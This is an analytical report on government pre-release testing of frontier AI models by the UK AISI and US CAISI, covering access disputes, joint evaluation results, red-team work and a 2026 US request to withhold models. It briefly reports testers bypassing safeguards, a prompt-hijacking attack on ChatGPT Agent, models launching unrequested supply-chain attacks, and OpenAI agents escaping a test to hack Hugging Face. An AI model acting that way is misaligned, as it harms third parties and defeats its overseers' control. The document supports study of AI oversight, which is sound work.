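Politico reported in April that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given AISI an unreleased model. It named Google DeepMind as the one exception, and the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the company had allowed tests of its Gemini model. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the Center for AI Safety called the most powerful model then publicly available, without giving AISI any time to test it first. This was the background to Jack Clark's remark about how difficult such testing was.

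Clark's point was reasonable, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. Early testers may therefore examine something different from the final product, while later testers have little time. But other developers faced the same difficulty, and Google DeepMind had still managed to give access.

Politico's report is hard to reconcile with Hogarth's claim in February that his staff were testing models from several companies. In May, however, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote only that it had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed". The singular fits Politico's account better, although AISI may have had other tests in progress. It reported "real engagement" from the leading companies and promised to share more later. The detailed results it published that month came from models that were already public, which it did not name.

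Members of Parliament also struggled to find out what had happened. When MPs asked Donelan in April which models AISI would test before release, she did not say. The committee said the reported lack of access would be a "major concern" if accurate, and asked whether developers had changed any models because of AISI's tests or had refused to. The trade publication Computer Weekly asked Donelan's department whether AISI had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide, but got no response, according to its article *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

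The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply on 10 January 2025, after a general election had brought Labour to power. Work was still under way to secure access agreements for tests before and after release, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. Fourteen months earlier, Clifford had told the same committee that the detailed agreements were being negotiated.

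### How access grew

Access had improved by the time of that reply. In June 2024 AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and shared the results with the US institute. Anthropic didn't mention giving AISI deep access, so a commentary on the launch, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, guessed that the access was probably shallow. The commentary's comparison with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off, was more useful.

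Such access was still unusual. The news service MLex, in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called Anthropic's decision to give AISI a model before launch "a rare move".

The US AI Safety Institute signed the first public agreements, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Under them, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release. It also planned to work with the UK's AISI on suggestions for making the models safer. This arrangement matched the division of labour in the testing statement.

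AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024 (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Officials said that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". The junior technology minister, Narayan (2025), said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the total was more than 30 by October 2025.

These totals suggest that AISI tested about as many models in the second year as in the first. They include models that it tested only after release, so they do not show how often it got early access. In an account of its early work, AISI said it had conducted "several" pre-deployment tests, without giving a number.

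The US institute kept its testing role when it became CAISI in 2025. OpenAI signed an updated agreement with it that summer, and in 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, five of the ten companies in the testing statement had made arrangements with the US institute, or six if Google counts separately from Google DeepMind.

The companies may have become more willing for several reasons. AISI had hired respected researchers, and government testers can offer knowledge of weapons and hacking that companies would struggle to get elsewhere. Voluntary testing may also help companies argue against compulsory testing. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, linked efforts to avoid strict rules to the closer relationships that OpenAI and Anthropic were building with testing bodies.

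### The record by model

The table lists the main models for which there is public information about whether governments tested them. It leaves out the tests of Chinese models that were done after release.

| Model | Developer and release | Government tester | Before or after release | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google DeepMind, version unclear | AISI | Before, according to Politico | No results |
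| Claude 3 | Anthropic, March 2024 | AISI had no early access | – | Politico reported the lack of access |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Anthropic, June 2024 | AISI | Before | That the test took place |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | Anthropic, 22 October 2024 | AISI and the US institute | Before | A joint technical report on 19 November |
| o1 | OpenAI, 5 December 2024 | AISI and the US institute | Before | A joint technical report on 18 December |
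| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind, March 2025 | AISI | After | That AISI had received the model |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI, July 2025 | AISI and CAISI | Before and after | Summaries of flaws and repairs |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | AISI and CAISI | Before and after | Short summaries |
| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind, November 2025 | AISI | Before | That AISI had access |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, announced April 2026 | AISI | Anthropic withheld it from the public | Findings on its cyber capabilities |

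AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The two reports from late 2024 remain unusually detailed, because both institutes described their methods and gave scores. But the report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four weeks after the model's release, and the report on o1 came out thirteen days after o1's release.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic gave the US and UK AI Safety Institutes access to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a "limited period" before release, according to the institutes' technical report on the model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The report does not give the number of days. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the two institutes had published results from parallel tests of an unreleased model.

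Each institute ran its own tests in four stages. Staff first tried the model on a small set of practice tasks and read its answers to find problems in the tests that might make it look less capable than it was. They then adjusted the instructions and software, ran the full tests, and finally reviewed the results and wrote them up. The institutes shared their first findings with Anthropic before the launch.

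In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model reasoned about what to do and proposed an action, which the software carried out inside an isolated virtual computer. The software then sent the result back to the model, and the cycle repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

The institutes tested the model on biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development, and they also tested its safeguards. They compared it with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

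| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cyber challenges at "apprentice" level | AISI | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | AISI | 47% | 35% |

The third row uses a different scale. A score of 0% means the agent did not improve the machine-learning model, and 100% means it matched the best improvement by humans.

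Some of the differences are too small to mean much. On the 40 public cyber challenges, the new model solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The institutes measured uncertainty with the standard error, *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores across tasks and *N* is the number of tasks. If each task counts as either solved or unsolved, a score of 32.5% on 40 tasks has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a different set of challenges could easily have reversed the order.

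The biology results depended heavily on the tools testers gave the model. The US institute used questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice problems about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat both the experts and the comparison models on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A test without tools would therefore have underestimated what a user with such software could do.

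AISI withheld its own biology results. The two institutes found that people could bypass the tested safeguards, in most cases with publicly known methods, but NIST noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and NIST does not mention any change the company made because of the findings.

The institutes also declined to judge whether the model was safe to release. In their technical report, they described the assessment as partial and preliminary, and warned readers not to treat it as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They expected users, who would have far more time, to find better ways to use the model and to break its safeguards. They had also spent much less running the model than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so a determined attacker with more money might have got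 more out of it.

### What changed in the test of o1

The joint test of o1 followed two months later and covered biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in their second technical report that the version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned to add before release. This is probably why they didn't test safeguards, since customers would have learned little about the product from results for unfinished ones.

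The early version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers changed their software to help the model recover from errors, then reran the full tests. They noted that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, so the published scores may understate what the released model could do.

For the cyber tests, the US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of the same 40 public challenges. An attempt failed if o1 had not found the answer after 100 messages. The main score was the share of challenges it solved at least once. This measure suits hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it has not. It also produces much higher scores than a single attempt would. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten.

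By this measure o1 solved 45% of the challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. Its average for a single attempt was 35%, against 30%. On AISI's own set of 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately, o1 and the best comparison model both scored 46% at apprentice level. On easier tasks, which AISI considered suitable for a technically minded non-expert, o1 scored 79% and the best comparison model 90%.

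From the American figures alone, o1 might have seemed a clear advance in hacking, but the British figures suggest little or no advance. This is a good reason to have more than one tester. Private challenges are also useful because public ones, with their solutions, may be in a model's training data.

Specialists from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read records of o1's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Few private evaluators could have enlisted these specialists, so their help was one of the clearer benefits of involving a government.

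### ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and the repairs

In 2025 the institutes put more effort into finding weaknesses that developers could fix. The best-documented case involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI described the work in September 2025, two months after it launched the product.

CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

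AISI, by contrast, began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, first for ChatGPT Agent and later for GPT-5. OpenAI gave it much deeper access than ordinary customers get, including unpublished details of how the safeguards worked and versions with some protections switched off. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes and to others by retraining the systems that detect dangerous requests.

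Anthropic published a similar account that month. Government testers had found such a serious weakness in one of its safeguards that the company redesigned the system instead of just fixing that fault.

These accounts are the strongest evidence that government testing made products safer. They come mainly from the developers, who benefit from looking cooperative and could leave out advice they ignored. But a company has little reason to invent serious flaws in its own product, and CAISI also published an account of the work.

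The ChatGPT Agent case is weaker evidence for testing before release. CAISI found the two flaws when customers were already using the product, although what it had learned from early access helped it find them. OpenAI could also fix the flaws after launch because it runs the product on its own servers, an option the developer of an open-weight model would not have had.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

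Google DeepMind was the most cooperative developer in early 2024, but a year later it faced the same accusation Politico had made against its rivals. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it "experimental", and published a model card about three weeks later.

On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK released a letter in which British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its safety commitments. According to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, the signatories included the former Defence Secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They wrote that releasing a Google model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI, but TIME established that it had not done so before release.

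The letter relied mainly on the commitments that Google and 15 other companies had made in Seoul in May 2024. These included a promise to be open about how outsiders, including governments, were involved in assessing a model's risks. Google had a weak answer to the complaint about publication, because people were using the model before the company had released even basic safety information. It had a better defence on early access, because the testing statement contains no promise of access, and in Seoul the companies agreed to explain how governments are involved, "if at all".

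Calling the model experimental was a weak excuse. Google made it available to users of its free service within days, so anyone who wanted to misuse it could try. If an experimental launch does not count as a release, a developer can give millions of people access to a model and later claim that governments tested it "before release". To be useful, a promise of early testing would need to define release as the first day the public can use the model.

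According to a parliamentary question, AISI had access to Gemini 3, Google's next major model, before its release in November 2025. Narayan (2026), who answered the question in *Artificial Intelligence* two months after the release, neither confirmed nor denied this. Google had given early access in 2024, withheld it for an important launch in 2025 and apparently given it again within eight months, with no change in British law in between.

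### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. AISI released its findings on the model six days later. Security experts cited the findings widely, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

AISI had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster. Unlike the short challenges of 2024, the simulation tests whether a model can keep a long operation going and recover from its own mistakes. A simulated network is still easier to attack than a well-defended real one, where staff may notice the intrusion and respond.

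The test was valuable even though Anthropic had already decided not to release the model publicly. A company that calls its own model too dangerous to sell is also advertising the model's power, and outsiders may reasonably question its motives. AISI had no product to promote, so its findings gave other governments and network operators better reason to take the warning seriously.

AISI's red team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's latest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said the companies try to fix such problems and report back. The Indian Express also reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. After two and a half years of testing, safeguards evidently still could not withstand a skilled team for long, but the six-hour figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long it took to break earlier versions.

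AISI was better equipped for this work than its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, while CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British sum seems to cover several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is still large. It helps explain why an American company with an American testing agreement would also let AISI test its model.

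### Meta, Mistral, Amazon and xAI

There is much less evidence that the other companies in the testing statement gave early access to their models. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their most recent models before release. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it was testing or could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

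Meta objected in 2024 to following any rules other than American ones. The international network's joint exercises used models from Meta and Mistral, but only ones that were already public. Early testing would have been especially useful for Meta's open-weight models.

Neither Mistral nor the French government has prominently described any government testing of the company's models before release. Amazon, which sells other developers' models as well as its own, is in a similar position. It was included in the testing statement, but no reports followed like the joint ones on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

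xAI went further than these three when it made its agreement with CAISI in 2026. An agreement shows that a company is willing to provide access in general, but not which models it has provided or how long the testers had. The same is true of Microsoft's agreement. Inflection AI, the remaining company in the statement, largely left the race in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff.

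Anthropic and OpenAI have often publicised their work with the institutes, which makes them look responsible. The other companies would have had the same reason to do so, so their silence is modest evidence that governments rarely tested their models before release, at least until 2026. It does not prove that a company refused, because AISI may have tested a model under a contract that prevents it from saying so.

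### What the testers could not see

AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train the leading models, according to The Indian Express. This makes test results harder to interpret. If a model fails to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the developer may have removed such material from the training data. Or the model may have learned the material but not produced it in the test, in which case a better method of questioning would bring it out. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that evaluators find it very hard to tell whether a model has unforeseen or dangerous capabilities without knowing what is in the training data.

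The testers also had limited time, though they have rarely said how much. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, after previously allowing several months. Clifford had predicted this pressure to MPs in 2023. A short test can reveal a serious danger that the model shows readily, but it is much less useful for ruling one out.

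The institutes could not always test the version that customers would get, as happened with o1. Testing an early version gives the developer more time to fix problems, but the developer's final changes may add a capability or weaken a safeguard. Ideally, the institutes would test an early version thoroughly and then check the final one. Both institutes also wanted to keep testing after release.

The public sees less of the findings than the testers do. In May 2024 Camrose (2024), the technology minister in the House of Lords, said in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI would publish findings where appropriate, given any proprietary, sensitive or national security information in them. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

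Security is a good reason to withhold detailed findings, but a weaker one for refusing to say whether AISI had access to a model before its launch. Disclosing this might reveal a company's plans while the launch is still secret, but not once the model is on sale. If ministers published a list of tested models some weeks after each launch, including when access began, MPs could see which companies were cooperating without learning anything dangerous.

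### Did a test ever delay a release?

No government or company has publicly identified a launch postponed because of an AISI or CAISI test. Ministers have not published the record of requested and refused changes that the Commons committee asked for in 2024.

A company may have delayed a release because of a test result without saying so publicly. If AISI warned a company about a weakness and the company spent an extra week repairing it, neither would have much reason to announce the delay. Companies often change launch dates, and a test result could be one of several reasons. Developers did act on what the institutes told them when they made repairs to ChatGPT Agent and to Anthropic's safeguards.

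There are also reasons to think such delays were rare or short. AISI could not order a delay, and the institutes declined to say whether a model was fit for release, so a company never had to defy an official verdict to launch one. The published tests of 2024 ended close to the release dates, when a delay would have been most expensive. Both sets of results were also unremarkable enough that the developers had no obvious reason to wait.

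Mythos is the most important case of a developer holding back a model in this period, but it is poor evidence that government tests led developers to do so. Anthropic cited its own fears and announced its decision before AISI published anything. AISI may have shared its findings with Anthropic earlier, but neither has said that the findings influenced the decision.

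## What happened when Washington asked developers to keep new models from British testers in 2026?

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, according to unnamed officials in both countries. It reportedly dropped the request by 11 October, and the next day a British minister said AISI was testing the latest models. The request probably did not breach the 2023 testing statement, which gives the leading role to the developer's home state, but it was hard to reconcile with what British ministers had said about the statement.

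### American limits on foreign access before September

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that would use it to fix flaws in their software. The White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials apparently feared that the wrong people would use the model for hacking. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the US government.

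The US government moved from requests to an order on 12 June, when Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order covered foreign employees inside the United States, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). At the time, the department did not disclose its security concern, which was apparently a narrow jailbreak.

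Two weeks later, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, Reddie reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Mythos 5 still returned only to approved US organisations, while Anthropic could release Fable 5 more widely, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 under government pressure. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) concluded that Washington was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had indicated it wouldn't.

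AISI had already tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a House of Lords debate in June, one speaker said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch. The speaker said that some of these could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. Once the order took effect, though, it applied to AISI's British staff as it did to other foreign nationals.

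Allied governments objected to these moves. The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. A South Korean official told MLex that direct US influence over releases had made the leading national AI safety institutes uneasy.

### Mythos 5.1 and the letters to Parliament

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

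A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, but they had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells the story in Russian. The Financial Times had already reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

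ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. That is wrong if Politico was right that AISI also missed Claude 3 in 2024, but withholding Mythos 5.1 was still a clear break with Anthropic's more recent practice.

OpenAI was still cooperating with AISI, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI found that in simulations the model often carried out supply-chain attacks without being asked, planting malicious code in software that others rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

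MPs were already pressing the government about AI testing. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), concerned an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. She also objected to Matt Clifford taking what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency. Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that developers would give access.

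Three days later Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had been trying to arrange a meeting since July. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) does not mention Mythos 5.1.

In a letter to Byrne that month, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also pointed to the early test of GPT-6 Astra and said AISI was in daily conversation with companies including Anthropic. The letter is the best public evidence that AISI did not have access to the model, but it does not show whether Anthropic or the US government decided to restrict access.

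Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the Financial Times story in the Commons with Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to CNA, Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried. Since people in both governments confirmed the request, it very likely happened. But neither government has published it, so its date,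 wording and any legal basis are unknown.

One reason the senior US official gave Politico was that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners got the models. This makes sense for models that can find and exploit software flaws, because whoever has one first can use it to repair their own networks. A day earlier, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

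The official also said, "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). Even if that was the policy, OpenAI still showed GPT-6 Astra to AISI before release, perhaps because US agencies had finished with it first. A rule that US agencies go first would still leave AISI time to test a model if they finished well before the launch.

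The security argument for withholding models is weaker for AISI than for foreign customers. AISI had handled unreleased models for more than two years, and it reports the flaws it finds to the models' developers. Withholding a model from AISI therefore delays testing that might find problems the American testers have missed. But each additional organisation with access to a dangerous model gives thieves another target, and a government that has not yet patched its own systems has some reason to limit access.

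Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's story, and OpenAI declined to comment when Bloomberg asked. ITPro asked both companies to confirm Politico's report but had received no answer when it published. Anthropic seemed to be complying, since it had not given AISI Mythos 5.1, but it could have made that decision before the request. It is unclear whether the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

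The British government avoided criticising Washington. It said AISI was working closely with the US government and both companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". Business Standard reported that officials also played down the effect on AISI. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had spent that week at the UN in New York arguing that AISI should play a leading role in AI safety and regulation.

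### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that US developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The next day Kanishka Narayan, by then Minister for AI, said at Imperial College London that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had talked with Washington and the developers for several weeks to "retain" access before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. "Retain" was a careful word, because ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

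Narayan's announcement did not settle whether OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing new models, because Gemini 4 Argon belongs to Google, which was not named in the reported request. Asked about access, Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain "will be able to test" the latest models, according to The Indian Express. His use of the future tense suggests that some of the testing had yet to begin.

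Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access was restored after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. If Washington's request also explains why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, the disruption lasted at least 40 days, from 1 September to 11 October.

Neither government has explained the reversal. British lobbying may have worked, or the American reviewers may have finished their reviews. The administration's wider position was also shifting. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

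AISI and Anthropic continued to work together. On 23 October they published a joint review of a July cybersecurity evaluation in which Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. When Anthropic reran the evaluation from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. However, AISI had access to Mythos 5 before the dispute, so the review is not evidence that AISI later got access to Mythos 5.1.

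### The December results on GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December AISI published results for two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far. AISI had spent five months building the test, which simulates the network of a fictional research company with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without a login for the network and had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator account. The results in the table come mainly from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

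| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no staff watching for intruders. A badly configured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Still, AISI thought the results were "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

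These results don't show that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. OpenAI had launched the public version about two weeks earlier, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Neither Help Net Security nor The Straits Times gives the date AISI got the model. Twelve runs of median length, done one after another, would take about eight days, so AISI could have done them all after the launch. The results do suggest that OpenAI was cooperating closely again, because AISI would normally need the company's help to run the model without its safeguards.

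### Did the request breach the testing statement?

The first argument in favour of the United States is the home-state clause. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and a review by US agencies is one way for Washington to ensure that outsiders evaluate their models. The clause lets other governments join only "as appropriate", and the home state was always likely to decide what was appropriate.

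The security condition on sharing test results supports this reading. If Washington may withhold a report on a dangerous model for security reasons, it would be odd to require Washington to let foreign officials use the model itself. The White House also did not ask either company to break a written promise.

The argument for Britain is based on the purpose of the same clause. The home state is supposed to make sure external evaluations happen, and asking developers to keep out an experienced external evaluator does the opposite. The statement also gives the home state no veto over a developer's arrangements with another government.

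The security condition also helps the United States less than it first appears, because it applies to test results and not to access to models. The statement leaves states where a model is deployed free to protect the public, but British officials would struggle to do so if the developer's home state had asked it not to let them examine the model before launch.

The answer also depends on which models the request covered. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so the clause on sharing results with countries where a model "will be deployed" did not yet apply to it. If the request covered the models launched on 22 September, and British customers could use them, Washington should at least have planned to tell Britain what American testers had found. It may have done so in private.

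On balance, the American reading is closer to the text. The request, as Politico described it, set an order for testing and did not exclude AISI permanently, and the statement sets no deadline for the home state to finish testing. But an open-ended review could leave AISI no time to test before launch, and the participants clearly wanted governments to cooperate. Britain could more fairly have complained that the request conflicted with its 2024 information-sharing partnership with the United States, though that was also only a political commitment, made by the Biden administration.

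The request is much harder to reconcile with the "privileged access" that Sunak announced in 2023, but the statement did not oblige Washington to respect that access.

### Depending on another country's developers

Britain has one of the strongest government testing teams in the world, but almost all the models it most needs to test belong to American companies. Reuters described Britain as having no major developer. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Washington could put the same pressure on its American parent company.

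AISI's expertise gives Britain some influence. Developers get free help from specialists, and other governments wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Mythos Preview. This gives companies a good reason to cooperate, but it matters less when their own government objects. In June the US government could cut off foreign users with a single letter, and in September it apparently needed only to ask. Companies that depend on Washington for export permission and government contracts have good reason to comply, and Britain had nothing comparable to threaten them with.

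Narayan admitted the problem on 12 October, when he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Part of his answer was to build more technology in Britain through the government's Sovereign AI programme and AI Hardware Plan. These may make Britain less dependent in some areas, but having a domestic developer would not give AISI any right to test American models.

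A delay would harm Britain's cyber security as well as AISI's prestige. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If AISI only gets a model on launch day, such warnings will reach British hospitals and companies after attackers have had time to try the model.

According to Inc. Russia, AISI warned in a letter to Burnham published on 30 November that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Testers who get access only shortly before release could therefore see a model late or, if it is never released, not at all.

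### Proposals for AISI

Some politicians want AISI's access to have a legal basis. The Lords speaker who criticised Anthropic's release of Fable 5 called for legislation on AISI's status. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions". Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, suggested making transparency a condition of operating in Britain, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

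A British law would help most against a company that preferred not to cooperate. It might also help a company resist an informal request from the White House, since the company could reply that British law left it no choice. But it would not override an American export order like the one in June. A developer facing both would probably obey Washington and delay its British launch, so British customers would wait for the model and AISI still wouldn't get access to it.

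Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They propose that it support British AI testing companies, partly through Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. It would also help set requirements for testers of AI used in critical infrastructure, and work on methods for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by tomsmilton, argues for investing in ways to check developers' claims about their systems.

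AISI could do most of this without Washington's permission, and Britain would keep the benefits if access stopped again. But this work would not replace early warning about a particular model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also caution that AISI could spread its technical staff too thinly.

Britain could also bargain jointly with other countries. In April Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She insisted this would not weaken ties with the United States. A joint demand for access would be harder to refuse, because a developer could more easily delay a launch in Britain alone than in all four countries.

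On 30 November Burnham proposed a wider agreement for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Its principles include independent checks on how developers manage risk, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The United States is a G20 member, so the plan needs the support of the government that asked developers to wait. To prevent a repeat, negotiators would have to settle when a review by the developer's home country must end and who else may test the model before its release.

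## Have disclosure and testing before release become legal duties since 2023?

Disclosure is now a legal duty in the European Union and California, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only China legally requires outside testing before release, and officials there mainly check public chatbots for forbidden content. Britain, which promoted both ideas in 2023, has no law on either. Labour promised binding rules in 2024, but by early December 2026 its government had not introduced a bill.

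### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were also voluntary but much more specific than the Declaration. Nine had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley Park. The other seven were Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese.

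Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set out the level at which a risk would become intolerable, how the company would stay below that level, and what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

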